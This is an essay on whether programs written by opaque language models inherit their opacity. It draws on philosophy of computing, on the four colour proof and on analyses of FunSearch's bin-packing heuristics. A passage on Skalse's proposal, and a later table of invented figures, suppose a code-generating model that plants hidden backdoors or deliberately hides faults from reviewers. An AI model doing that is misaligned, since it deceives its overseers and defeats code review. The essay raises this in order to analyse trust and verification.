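# Does Code Written by an Opaque Language Model Inherit the Model's Opacity?

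## What would it mean for code to inherit a model's opacity?

A language model is a neural network that produces text a small piece at a time, and some of that text is program code. Once the model has written a program, the program is an ordinary file that people can read, edit and run without the model. But nobody, including the model's developers, can fully explain why the model wrote that program and not a slightly different one. The program may inherit this opacity, or it may be understandable even though the model is not. The difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on the program.

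Researchers call a system *opaque* when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow its reasons for producing them. A language model is opaque even though its owner can look at everything inside it. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Anyone who has the file can print every weight and trace every multiplication, but the printout contains no rule that a person could state and check. Duede and Davey (2024) argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that people can inspect the weights but cannot survey them. They attribute this to the number of dimensions, the nonlinearity and the partly random way in which training sets the values. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every frontier lab now has a team working to understand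 what its own AI is doing.

### Programs that choose actions

The clearest cases come from control, where a system has to pick one action after another, as in steering a car or landing a spacecraft. The usual modern method is reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error until its actions earn a high score. The result is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes. A *programmatic policy* uses a program instead of a network. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in landing a simulated craft on a pad. It is a Python function that reads eight numbers (position, speed, tilt, spin, whether each leg touches the ground), does a little arithmetic and returns one of four engine commands.

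A model's first attempt at such a policy is often poor, so researchers put the model inside a loop, called *program search*. The model proposes a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, the loop keeps the best programs, and the model revises them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a version in which a language model with fixed weights writes a Python policy, automatic checks confirm that the code is well formed and runs, several agents play a game using it, and the results go into the next prompt. Hu and colleagues keep a pool of sixteen programs and pick parents from it, choosing higher scorers more often. The model sees the parents' code and pictures of how they behaved, and the search is limited to 2,000 requests to the model per task. FunSearch, which searches for mathematical constructions, uses the same kind of loop. A program's *generator* is whatever produced it, either a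 model alone or a model inside a search.

Progress in these loops is uneven. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a model revise controllers for six Atari games, and 72% of the 360 episodes scored below the best controller the same run had already found. They therefore reported the best controller from each run, regardless of when it appeared. In Pong, one revision raised the score from −8 to +18. The early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. After a game in which the paddle kept arriving late, the model changed the controller to aim for where the ball would be five ticks later and cut the tolerance to 4 pixels.

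### The argument that opacity stays behind

Here is the case for trusting such a program without understanding the model.

1. Once it exists, the program runs without the model.
2. The program's text, its inputs and the platform it runs on fix its behaviour.
3. People can inspect the text.
4. So the model's opacity does not matter to anyone deciding whether to trust the program.

This is a good argument, and much depends on it, including the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse's proposal to have opaque models write readable programs.

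Premise 1 is true of the systems above. The controllers of Ahmed and colleagues pick an action in 11.4 microseconds, whereas asking a language model for every move took 1.29 seconds. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various game and control environments and let it write policies for them. The finished policies played with no further calls to the model. In *AutoHarness* (2026), running a pure-code policy on sixteen one-player text games cost close to nothing, while the comparison runs that used GPT-5.2 directly cost about $640. The same paper left two-player games out of this experiment because they often need heavy search during play. The premise is false of any program that queries a language model while it runs, so the argument does not apply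 to those programs.

Most of the argument's force comes from the absence of any author in Premise 2. If a person and a model write the same file, character for character, the two copies will always do the same thing on the same machine with the same inputs. The platform, which is easy to forget, includes the hardware, the programming language and any borrowed libraries.

Premise 3 distinguishes code from a neural network. Hu and colleagues go further and claim that both the finished code and the search that led to it are open, since they can trace the ancestors of a winning program and see what changed at each step.

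Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion still depends on the assumption that knowing what a program does is enough to trust it, and that we will learn what it does by inspecting it.

### A heating controller with the number 0.37 in it

Suppose a language model used in a search wrote the following function, which runs once a minute and decides whether a heater should be on.

```python
def heater(room, target, was_on):
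    """Return True to run the heater for the next minute."""
    gap = target - room
    if room > 30:
        return False
    if gap > 0.37:
        return True
    if gap < -0.37:
        return False
    return was_on
```

A reader can work out in a minute what the program does, without knowing who wrote it. If the target is 20 degrees and the heater is off, it stays off as the room cools to 19.7. At 19.6 the gap is 0.4, so the heater comes on, and it stays on until the room is warmer than 20.37. Between these limits, the last line leaves the heater as it is. Above 30 degrees the heater is off whatever the target.

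(There is one wrinkle, and it belongs to the platform. On paper, a room at exactly 19.63 leaves the heater off, because 0.37 is not greater than 0.37. In ordinary Python the heater comes on. Binary arithmetic cannot store 19.63 exactly, and the subtraction comes out at roughly 0.370000000000001. It hardly matters for a heater.)

It is harder to tell why the program is built that way. A heater needs some band around the target temperature, or it would switch on and off all day, but it is unclear why the band is 0.37 when a person would have written 0.5. The number may fit the jitter of a cheap thermometer, it may balance comfort against wear on the switch, or it may be arbitrary. The model can be asked, but its answer would be another output of the same opaque system and may not give the real reason.

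Published policies are full of specific numbers. A StarCraft policy from Zhang and colleagues makes a unit retreat when the nearest enemy of one type comes within 2.8 map units, and raises the distance to 5.7 for a few steps after the unit has attacked. The tactic is clearly hit and run, but the rule doesn't show why the distance is 5.7 rather than 5.5. The Lunar Lander program uses 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6, and the model explained that it had increased sensitivity to vertical speed and lowered thresholds so that the craft reacts sooner. Yet the thresholds in the winning program, 0.10 and 0.15, are higher than the 0.05 in the program that Hu and colleagues used to start the search. The comparison is rough because the multipliers that feed into the thresholds also changed, and the explanation may be true of the change from the previous draft. A reader would need that draft to check.

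How the program was selected also matters. Suppose the search tried four hundred versions of the heater program in one simulated house and kept the version with the lowest energy bill. The version with 0.37 may have won because of how that house leaks heat, but none of this appears in the program's ten lines. A program's *provenance* includes the generator, the prompts, the rejected candidates and the rule that picked the winner. A complete log would establish the provenance of 0.37 but wouldn't explain why the model proposed the number. A heating engineer might be able to explain why 0.37 suits the house without seeing the log.

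Sometimes the language model doesn't choose the numbers in the code. For walking robots and similar tasks, Ahmed and colleagues have the model specify only the quantities the controller should use, such as a joint's speed or a signal that repeats with each stride. A separate numerical search then changes the weights on those quantities at random and moves them in the directions that score better. Someone who understood the language model perfectly would learn nothing from it about why one of those weights has the value it does.

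### Two definitions from the philosophy of computing

Philosophers studied opacity before language models could write useful code, mainly because of scientific simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of this because of the kind of creature they are. Beisbart later proposed that opacity comes in degrees, measured by how hard it is for people to know and understand why an outcome arises.

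Humphreys defines opacity as a property of a process relative to a person, so the question "is the heater program opaque?" is incomplete until we specify the process and the person. At least two processes are involved. The program turns a temperature reading into a decision, and a programmer can know all of that process. The language model turned a prompt into the program's ten lines of Python, and at present nobody knows all of that process.

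Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A system has *algorithmic* (or functional) transparency when people can know the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. It has *structural* transparency when people understand how the code carries out those rules, which takes more than being able to read the code. For the heater, the rule is "stay within 0.37 of the target", and the structural part is seeing that `return was_on` keeps the heater from flickering. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular machine with particular data. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip stored bits in a balloon-borne telescope, a fault that reading the program would not reveal. Creel argues that a system can have any one kind of transparency without the others.

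All of these methods can show us what the finished heater program does, but none of them reveals the reason for 0.37 or the four hundred rejected versions.

Reading code also can't answer every question about what it will do, even when the code is fully clear. Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, argues that transparency belongs to a computational task and not to a piece of software, so the same word processor can be transparent when someone types a letter and fairly opaque when they change the page layout. Similarly, a reader can tell from the heater's code whether it will be on at 19.5 degrees, but not how often it will switch on in January, because that depends on the walls and the weather.

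### The same gap in the other direction

A readable program from an opaque model is a clear product of an obscure process. The reverse is true of neural networks, which are opaque even though the process that produces them is clear. Duede and Davey point out that there is nothing mysterious about how people train a network. The procedure adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measured error, and beginners in machine learning often have to program it themselves. Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides learning from the algorithm that the system ends up with, and notes that people can know the first without knowing the second.

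She gives an older example that is closer to program search. In genetic programming, a computer randomly swaps and mutates fragments of programs and keeps the fittest, generation after generation. Each step is simple, but the resulting programs are often long and unintuitive, and people struggle to understand them even though the source code is available and no language model was involved.

So clarity does not pass automatically from a process to its product, and it would be odd to assume that opacity must. This gives some support to the argument that a model's opacity does not carry over to its code, but it only rules out the claim that a program has to inherit its generator's opacity. Whether a particular program does is still open, and genetic programming shows that source code can itself be opaque.

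### Where the argument can give way

The argument depends most on premise 3, that people can inspect the text. Reading a program may not amount to understanding it, and Hinsen treats published source code as necessary but not sufficient for critical inspection. The premise is also harder to meet for long programs, since reading ten thousand lines takes far more attention than reading the ten lines on heating. If another language model reads the code instead, people are no longer inspecting it, and the process again involves an opaque system, which premise 1 had removed.

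The trouble with premise 2 is that a program's behaviour can be fixed by its code on every input without anyone knowing what that behaviour is. Tests check only some inputs, and a program search picks its winner by its score on the inputs it tried. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs, but it needs a precise statement of what the program must do, and it depends on the platform behaving as assumed.

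Two further questions bear on the step to the conclusion. The first is whether people can ever be entitled to trust a result when they cannot understand its maker. The second is whether a program's behaviour is all that matters about it, which is an unstated assumption of the argument. That assumption is harder to defend when people have reason to care what wrote a program even after they have read it.

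## Can a result be trusted when its maker cannot be understood?

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about whoever wrote it, but a weak chess player who asks for a move has to trust both the adviser's skill and the adviser's wish to help. Joar Skalse's *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023), a short, informal post, starts from this contrast. Much of what people want from AI resembles the chess advice. They want decisions better than their own, or at least decisions that nobody has to supervise, so they have no easy way to check what they get.

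Skalse sees three ways of dealing with this at present:

- People can check every answer themselves, and use AI only where they are able to.
- They can build up trust in the model, by attacking it to see what goes wrong or through *interpretability* research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network.
- They can build up trust in the training process that produced the model.

An opaque model can write a program that people understand, and the program then gives the answers. If the program plays chess, someone who trusts it can trust its moves without being able to judge the moves or the model.

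His main example is medical advice. Suppose developers train a language model never to recommend homeopathy, then spend weeks trying to trick it into doing so. If they fail, they can be fairly sure, but not very sure, that it never will, because they can't try every input or make sense of the weights. If the model instead writes an *expert system*, a program that works through explicit rules, someone may be able to show from the rules that no input leads to homeopathy. Skalse was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 could already write a decent system of this kind with a little direction, though he reported no test.

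### Tasks that may be too messy for rules

Perhaps no understandable program can do the jobs that matter. Skalse doesn't know whether one could do the work of a chief executive, but he argues that this worry applies equally to interpretability research. If researchers could fully explain a network that ran a company, their explanation would describe how to run a company, and somebody could write it as a program. So full explanation of a network ("strong interpretability") is possible only if an understandable program exists for the same task.

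The argument seems right, but it covers only complete explanations. Researchers might settle for much less, such as a dependable test of whether a network is lying, which wouldn't explain how to run a company. The argument also shows only that the program exists. The program might have ten million parts, or a model might never find it. Skalse grants this last point, since people can't write programs for everything they can do, and models may have the same trouble.

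One commenter on the post objected that every example of intelligence we have, whether a brain or a neural network, is a large and messy product of optimisation, and that none is an expert system. Skalse replied that if intelligence can't be interpreted, then strong interpretability fails too. Another commenter asked for a hard task on which a rule-based system beats a small neural network trained on GPT-4's demonstrations. Skalse had no example. He thought the main problem with the old rule-based systems was the labour they took. IBM's Watson took a large team four years, while a fleet of language models might put in a thousand years of programming over a weekend. This doesn't answer the commenter's objection that a pile of special-case rules might be no sturdier than the network, since faster programming would only add more rules.

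A friendlier commenter suggested combining readable code with a neural network. Strong chess programs have to value odd features of a position simply because they tend to go with winning. A language model could write a thousand small functions that each detect one feature, such as whether White still has both bishops, and a neural network could weigh them. People could read the functions, and the network could be smaller than one that did the whole job. Skalse agreed that some opaque parts would probably remain in practice. He also defended rules of the form "do X because it works on average", provided that people understand X, and gave the example of starting a maze from the end. The heating controller's 0.37-degree band is a rule of this sort, since anyone can understand it even if the only reason for the number is that it did well.

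### The condition on the model

Another reader of the post asked how anyone would check that the model writing the program was safe. In theory nobody has to, Skalse said, because they can check the program instead. Then he made a concession. People must at least be able to get the model to write code "without hiding any trojans or backdoors that you are not able to detect". (A backdoor is hidden behaviour that some particular input sets off.)

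If reviewers can find every backdoor, the model's intentions make no difference, but otherwise reviewers have to trust the model not to plant one. Skalse expects it to be much easier to make a model trustworthy in this way than to make an independent AI agent trustworthy, because writing software is a short-sighted task that requires no lasting goals. This is plausible for a model that writes one function on request, but less plausible for a coding agent that runs its program, studies the failures and revises it over many rounds.

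### Four colours and 1,834 configurations

Philosophers began arguing about results that nobody can check by hand long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour, a result known as the four colour theorem. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) calls their proof the first major computer-assisted one. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to calculations on 1,834 configurations, which a program carried out. According to Duede and Davey, the calculations took more than a month of continuous computing, and there is still no proof of the theorem that people can check without a computer.

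In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that such a proof had changed what mathematics is. He thought belief in the theorem depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. People learn whether that is true from experience, as they learn whether a thermometer is accurate. So he accepted that we know the theorem, but held that we know it the way we know the result of an experiment, whereas other theorems are known *a priori*, by reasoning alone.

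Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, basing his argument on a comparison with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may remember proving a certain lemma (a smaller result that the proof uses) the day before. She carries on without testing her memory, and her published proof contains no premise about how good her memory is. Her grounds for the lemma are the reasoning she remembers, and she is entitled to rely on her memory until she has some reason to doubt it. Burge calls memory a *rational resource*, and he thinks a computer can be one too. He had already defended a similar view about taking other people's word for things, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* presents his work on computer proofs as an extension of it.

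Duede and Davey accept this and explain when a computer qualifies. Appel and Haken's machine did what they would have done, only faster and without tiring. At any moment, Appel and Haken could in principle have said which configuration it was working on and what stage it had reached. Duede and Davey call this *mathematical transparency*. It amounts to Creel's algorithmic and structural transparency together, so it doesn't require anyone to observe the month-long computation.

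Tymoczko's defenders can point out that Appel and Haken had to test their program, and that testing is experience. Duede and Davey reply that the tests only showed that the machine could do the reasoning, and that the reasoning is what supports the theorem. This distinction probably doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a heating controller is safe, since they won't care whether their knowledge counts as a priori. But they should care about the transparency condition, because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program. If a language model had written Appel and Haken's program, and the two men had studied it until they could say what it was doing at every step, they would have had the same grounds for believing its output.

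### When only the record speaks for the answer

Duede and Davey then imagine replacing the program with a neural network. A mathematician trains it on many graphs (networks of points and lines), some that can be coloured with four colours and some that cannot. She tests it on graphs that were not in its training data, and it makes no mistakes. When she runs it on the 1,834 configurations, it classifies every one as colourable.

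This is strong evidence for the theorem, but Duede and Davey say it is only *inductive* evidence, the kind that comes from a run of past successes. Nobody knows what procedure the network follows, so nobody can say that it has done the mathematician's reasoning for her. Burge describes a similar case with a human, a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius is nearly always right, people have good reason to believe the next claim, but Duede and Davey don't count that belief as mathematical knowledge.

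Now suppose that the network classifies one of the 1,834 as impossible to colour, and the mathematician checks that case by hand and finds the network is right. She would know that the theorem was false. The network's opacity would no longer matter, because anyone could check the counterexample.

Something similar has happened with a language model, in FunSearch's work on *cap sets*. Here, a cap set is a collection of eight-digit lists, with every digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, all the lists that use only 0 and 1 form a cap set. Three such digits add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all the same, so three lists that broke the rule would have to be identical. That set has 2⁸ = 256 members. The largest previously known cap set had 496, and FunSearch found one with 512. Each program in its search builds a candidate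 set, and human mathematicians confirmed the 512-member set.

Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check the set. Doing so by hand would be tedious. Any two lists determine the one list that would complete a forbidden triple, so the direct check is to go through all 130,816 pairs and make sure the completing list is never in the set. A dozen lines of easily understood code can do this almost instantly. In practice, people would probably use such a program, and their trust in the set would rest on it.

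The cap set result is unusually easy to verify, because people could check the set and ignore the program that built it. The set of 512 points would still be valid if that program had been unreadable. A controller that lands a spacecraft issues a long series of engine commands in situations that may never recur, so people have no finished object to check and have to judge the controller itself.

### A checker for proofs that nobody can read

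Suppose a language model outputs a purported proof of a theorem, and the proof is too long for anyone to read. Duede and Davey argue that people can still come to know the theorem if the model has to write its proof in a strict format, such as the formal language Lean, where every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a standard rule.

Somebody can then write a short program that goes through the proof line by line. This program is a *checker*, a simpler tool that verifies a result without relying on whatever produced it. It is transparent in the way that Appel and Haken's program was, because an observer could say at any point what it was doing. For instance, it might be checking inference 15,435 and confirming a use of *modus ponens*, the rule that takes you from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". If the checker reports no errors, its users know that a correct proof exists,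 and therefore that the theorem is true, even though nobody understands the model or has read the proof. If the model only outputs a claim to have a proof and can't produce one, they can judge that claim only by the model's record.

A new proof of the four colour theorem appeared in 2005, and a mechanical proof system had checked it from beginning to end.

A model's opacity need not carry over to what it writes. People can trust the result without understanding the model, and with a suitable checker they need not even read it. But they have to understand the checker, and it has to cover the whole claim. Duede and Davey leave open how far this method can extend outside mathematics.

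Some philosophers think that even in mathematics a checker gives people less than they want from a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof's formal correctness, meaning that someone could translate it into a formal system, is neither necessary nor sufficient for its value to mathematicians. They draw on Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians get their methods and concepts from the search for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson deliberately don't centre their case on justification, so it doesn't conflict with Duede and Davey's. Their case is also relevant to programs, because an engineer who has to adapt a controller to a new building needs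 to know why it works, and she can't learn that from a certificate that it works in the old building.

### Reliability without looking inside

Everything so far assumes that somebody understands either the program or the checker. Durán (2025) rejects this assumption in *Beyond transparency*. In his theory, *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm is one that would give true outputs most of the time over a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet.

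He compares algorithms with microscopes. Microscopes are reliable because the laws of optics guide their construction, their users know what they are looking at, and a scientific community can accept or reject what those users report. For algorithms, he looks at technical performance, such as error rates and comparisons with real data. He also looks at whether experts and established science have shaped the algorithm, and at how other researchers have received its results after debate and replication.

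A good score alone doesn't satisfy Durán. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán says these results don't justify calling anyone a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, which the network didn't take into account.

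Suppose that a language model has written a thousand heating controllers for houses, that 990 of them have worked well, and that it has just written another. Hinsen points out that trust of Durán's kind is practical only for mature software with many users, because other software never accumulates enough confirmed uses. A controller that a search produced last night has no record. A reliabilist could answer that the relevant algorithm is the language model and that the controller is one of its outputs. That seems a fair reading of Durán's definition, but then it matters which tasks the record covers. Success with controllers for houses may be very weak evidence that the model can write one for a hospital. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its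 recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

The generator's record also affects how much confidence an inspection justifies. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of serious faults and never rejects a sound program. The invented numbers below show what happens to a thousand programs from each of three generators. The third generator hides its faults on purpose, so the reviewer catches only 10% of them.

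| Generator | Faulty programs | Faults caught | Faulty programs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 6 | 4 of 994 (0.4%) |
| Careless | 200 | 120 | 80 of 880 (9%) |
| Hides its faults | 200 | 20 | 180 of 980 (18%) |

The reviewer reads with the same care each time, but an accepted program from the careless generator is more than twenty times as likely to be faulty as one from the careful generator. If the reviewer caught every fault, the last column would be zero in all three rows and the generator's record would no longer matter. Someone with a proof-checker is in this position, but anyone with a weaker check still relies partly on the generator. The reviewer's usual success rate also doesn't show how often they will catch faults that a generator hides, which is why Skalse needed his condition about backdoors.

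### Human programmers are opaque too

People routinely rely on code written by strangers whose thinking they can't inspect, such as the braking software in their cars, so it may seem unfair to distrust code because the language model that wrote it is opaque. Much human code is also hard to explain after the fact, and the person who chose a particular number in it may have left the company. Durán notes that programmers don't document every line, and that even full documentation doesn't guarantee understanding. Hinsen adds that traditional software can be just as opaque to its users as a machine learning model when the source code is the only description of what it does.

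Koskinen (2023) thinks that the two cases differ, at least in science. Scientists depend on plenty of work that they can't check themselves. On the view she discusses, they do this by trusting colleagues who can take responsibility for the work, within institutions that hold those colleagues to account. An AI system isn't a responsible agent, so scientists can rely on it but can't trust it in this sense, and because it is opaque, they rely on it blindly. *Of opaque oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample from scientific practice. Zakharova (2025) also defends opaque knowledge, as long as it is properly integrated into the collective work of science.

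Hinsen calls AlphaFold's predictions unreliable, but very useful when experiments confirm them. Biologists can do without a responsible agent inside the network because they can check its predictions by experiment. This counts against Koskinen's general claim, but it gives little reassurance to someone who installs a controller and has no equivalent test.

Human authors also offer things that a model offers only in part, or not at all.

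A programmer asked why her code uses 0.37 might say that the thermometer jitters by about 0.3 degrees, and a colleague could measure the jitter. A model can give the same answer, and the colleague can check it in the same way. The source of the answer matters more if the question is whether the author had some other purpose. People also misremember and invent reasons, but colleagues can compare a programmer's explanation with her notes, her emails and what she says later.

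She is also accountable. She can lose her job or her licence, which gives her a reason to take care. A model can't lose either, but the company that sells its code can pay damages, and the engineer who approved the code can answer for the decision. Holding the engineer accountable makes later programs safer only if the engineer had a fair chance of finding the fault.

Models and human programmers compare more evenly on the length of their track records. A model can write more programs in a month than a person writes in a career, so evidence about it can build up quickly. But developers replace their models, and nobody knows how much of the old model's record applies to the new one. A model might also put the same mistake into a thousand programs, whereas the mistakes of a thousand engineers would vary.

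Reviewers know where human programmers tend to make mistakes, both from experience and from famous failures such as Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. If language models make mistakes in other places, the same reviewers will miss more of them. Familiarity only helps so much, whoever wrote the code. Hinsen observes that a slightly defective microscope gives a distorted image, which an experienced user will recognise, whereas a small defect in software can cause errors of any kind and any size.

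The comparison with human programmers shows that people can reasonably use code without understanding its author's mind. Whether they should trust a model's code as much as a person's depends on how often each makes mistakes and how many of those mistakes a reviewer will find.

### A proof comes with the statement it proves

Skalse's comparison between programs and proofs fails in one important respect. The last line of a proof is the theorem, so anyone checking the proof can see the claim, but a program doesn't include a statement of what it should do. For example, the heating controller's code switches the heater on when the room is more than 0.37 degrees too cold, without showing whether it should. A reader can work out everything the program does and still not know whether it is correct, because that depends on a standard outside the code.

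That standard is a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. Hinsen compares it to a contract between the software and its users. Software that departs from the contract has a defect, and users who need something that isn't in the contract are using the wrong software. He says that such contracts rarely exist because they take so much work to write, verify and maintain. Skalse's medical example works because he supplies a very short specification himself, "never recommend homeopathy". Writing one for "give good medical advice" would be much harder.

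Durán describes a case where doctors judged risk by a different standard than a prediction system used. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a system that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient, and found that it rated people with asthma as low risk. The statistics were accurate, but doctors assumed that the scores compared patients who received the same care, when they actually reflected differences in care. If a program used the scores to decide whom to send home, its rule about asthma could be readable and true to the hospital's records and still be dangerous. A reader would have to know what the scores were for to find the fault.

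Mathematicians face a milder form of this problem when they write an informal idea in formal terms. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never play the role in software that proofs play in mathematics, partly because the specifications of many real programs are so complex. They opened an earlier version of the paper with a remark by the logician J. Barkley Rosser about precise definitions of logical correctness and the intuitive idea behind them: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" This isn't much of a worry for the four colour theorem, because its statement takes one sentence and mathematicians can agree on what it means. For the heating controller, somebody would first have to decide how cold a room may get and how much comfort is worth a lower bill, and neither can be determined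 from the ten lines of Python.

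## Does being able to read a program mean understanding it?

Someone with a specification still has to check whether the program meets it, and readable code is supposed to make this possible. Researchers who use language models to search for programs often present readability as a main benefit. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and claimed that its programs tend to be interpretable, or at least more interpretable than a bare list of answers.

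One of their test problems was *online bin packing*. Items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. People usually do this with a *heuristic*, a rule that tends to give good answers but doesn't guarantee the best one. BestFit picks the bin where the item leaves the least room, FirstFit picks the first bin on the list with enough room, and WorstFit picks the part-filled bin with the most room.

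FunSearch kept most of the packing program fixed and had a language model rewrite a single function, which scores every bin for the incoming item. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. The best functions were short and beat both BestFit and FirstFit. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed them in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, and in the final version of June 2026 they still conclude that the functions are readable but largely opaque, even to specialists.

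### Ten lines that never matter

The easiest of these functions to follow is c12. It is for bins that hold 150 units and items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The function works out how much room the item would leave in each bin and looks up a score:

| Room left after adding the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
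| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.98 |
| 19 or 20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives. The bins have 45, 55, 65 and 150 units of room, and the last bin is empty. The item would leave 5 units in the first bin (a score of 2), 15 in the second (0.97), 25 in the third (0.99) and 110 in the empty one (0.99). The first bin has the highest score, so the item goes there, as it would under BestFit.

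Without that bin, BestFit would use the bin with 55 units of room, but c12 scores that bin at 0.97 and both the bin with 65 and the empty bin at 0.99. The packing program breaks ties in favour of the earlier bin, so the item goes into the bin with 65. If that bin were gone too, c12 would open the empty bin, even though the item fits in the one with 55.

The program never chooses a bin that scores from 0.9 to 0.98, because some bin always scores 0.99. An empty bin is always available, and even the largest item leaves 50 units in it. Herrmann and Pallez point out that the ten lines of the function that cover 8 to 20 leftover units can therefore be deleted. Those cases then fall through to the test for 21 units or less and score 0.98, and the program makes the same choices. The test for 21 has to stay, because without it these bins would score 0.99, tie with the empty bin and start to receive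 items.

A reader who doesn't know this might wonder for a while why a bin with 12 units left deserves a higher score than a bin with 9. The answer depends on the largest item size and the supply of empty bins, and neither appears in the function. The function would also give the top score of 4 to a bin that is too small for the item, because the space left over would be negative and therefore less than 2. It works only because the surrounding program leaves such bins out. This is the tidied version; the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) explains that the researchers removed unused lines, renamed variables and added comments to make the functions easier to read.

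On problems with 500 items, c12 uses about 2% fewer bins than BestFit. Herrmann and Pallez suspect this is because there are many items to pack and none is smaller than 20. If an item of 40 goes into the bin with 55 units of room, the 15 units left over are useless. If the bin stays open, an item of size 48 to 55 will fill it almost completely, and about one item in ten is that size. Waiting helps only if plenty of items are still to come, and with fewer than 90 items BestFit does better on average. None of this is written in c12 either, so a reader has to know what the items are like.

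### A threshold that appears nowhere in the code

The function c14 is much shorter than c12 and much harder to understand. It is for bins that hold 100 units and items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, in this case a bell-like curve centred near 40. Let *r* be the room in a bin, *s* the size of the item and *m* the most room in any bin, which is 100 whenever a bin is empty. For each bin, c14 first calculates

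(r − m)²/s + r²/s² + r²/s³

It then flips the sign of the result for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

Herrmann and Pallez could follow the function as far as the sign flip. At that point only a bin that the item fills exactly has a positive score, so the program would choose such a bin if there were one. Otherwise it would almost always choose the emptiest bin, which means opening a new one. The subtraction changes this by making a bin's score depend on which bin comes before it.

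For example, if an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have 50, 70 and 100 units of room, the bins' scores after the sign flip are −64.1, −25.6 and −6.4. The table gives the final scores for the same bins listed in two different orders.

| Order of the bins | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 100 | −64.1, 38.5, 19.2 | The bin with 70 |
| 70, 50, 100 | −25.6, −38.5, 57.7 | The empty bin |

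The item and the bins are the same in both rows, and only the order of the list has changed. Nothing about packing explains why the order should matter.

To find out what c14 does in practice, Herrmann and Pallez ran it beside WorstFit on 50,000 items and compared their decisions on each item. When both used a part-filled bin, they usually picked the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit did not. In those cases, the item would have left less than about 20 units of room in the bin WorstFit used. So c14 roughly follows this rule: fill a bin exactly if possible, otherwise use the emptiest part-filled bin if more than about 20 units will remain, and otherwise open a new bin.

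They later put the threshold at 21, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They also warn that c14 departs from their rule fairly often. In the second row of the table, for example, c14 opened the empty bin even though the item would have left 30 units in the bin with 70. They describe only the experiments that worked, but mention that they needed several attempts.

Comments in the code don't necessarily help. Herrmann and Pallez also examined a function from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics. One of its lines adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the room left after adding the item would be more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. The comment beside the line describes this as an adjustment "to penalize large bins". But the item goes into the bin with the highest score, so the line favours bins with a lot of room, contrary to the comment.

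### Two numbers in place of a formula

Once Herrmann and Pallez knew what c12 and c14 did, they could write the shared idea as a rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*.

1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, put it in the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the part-filled bins where at least *b* units would remain, and choose among them with FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
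3. If there are none, open a new bin.

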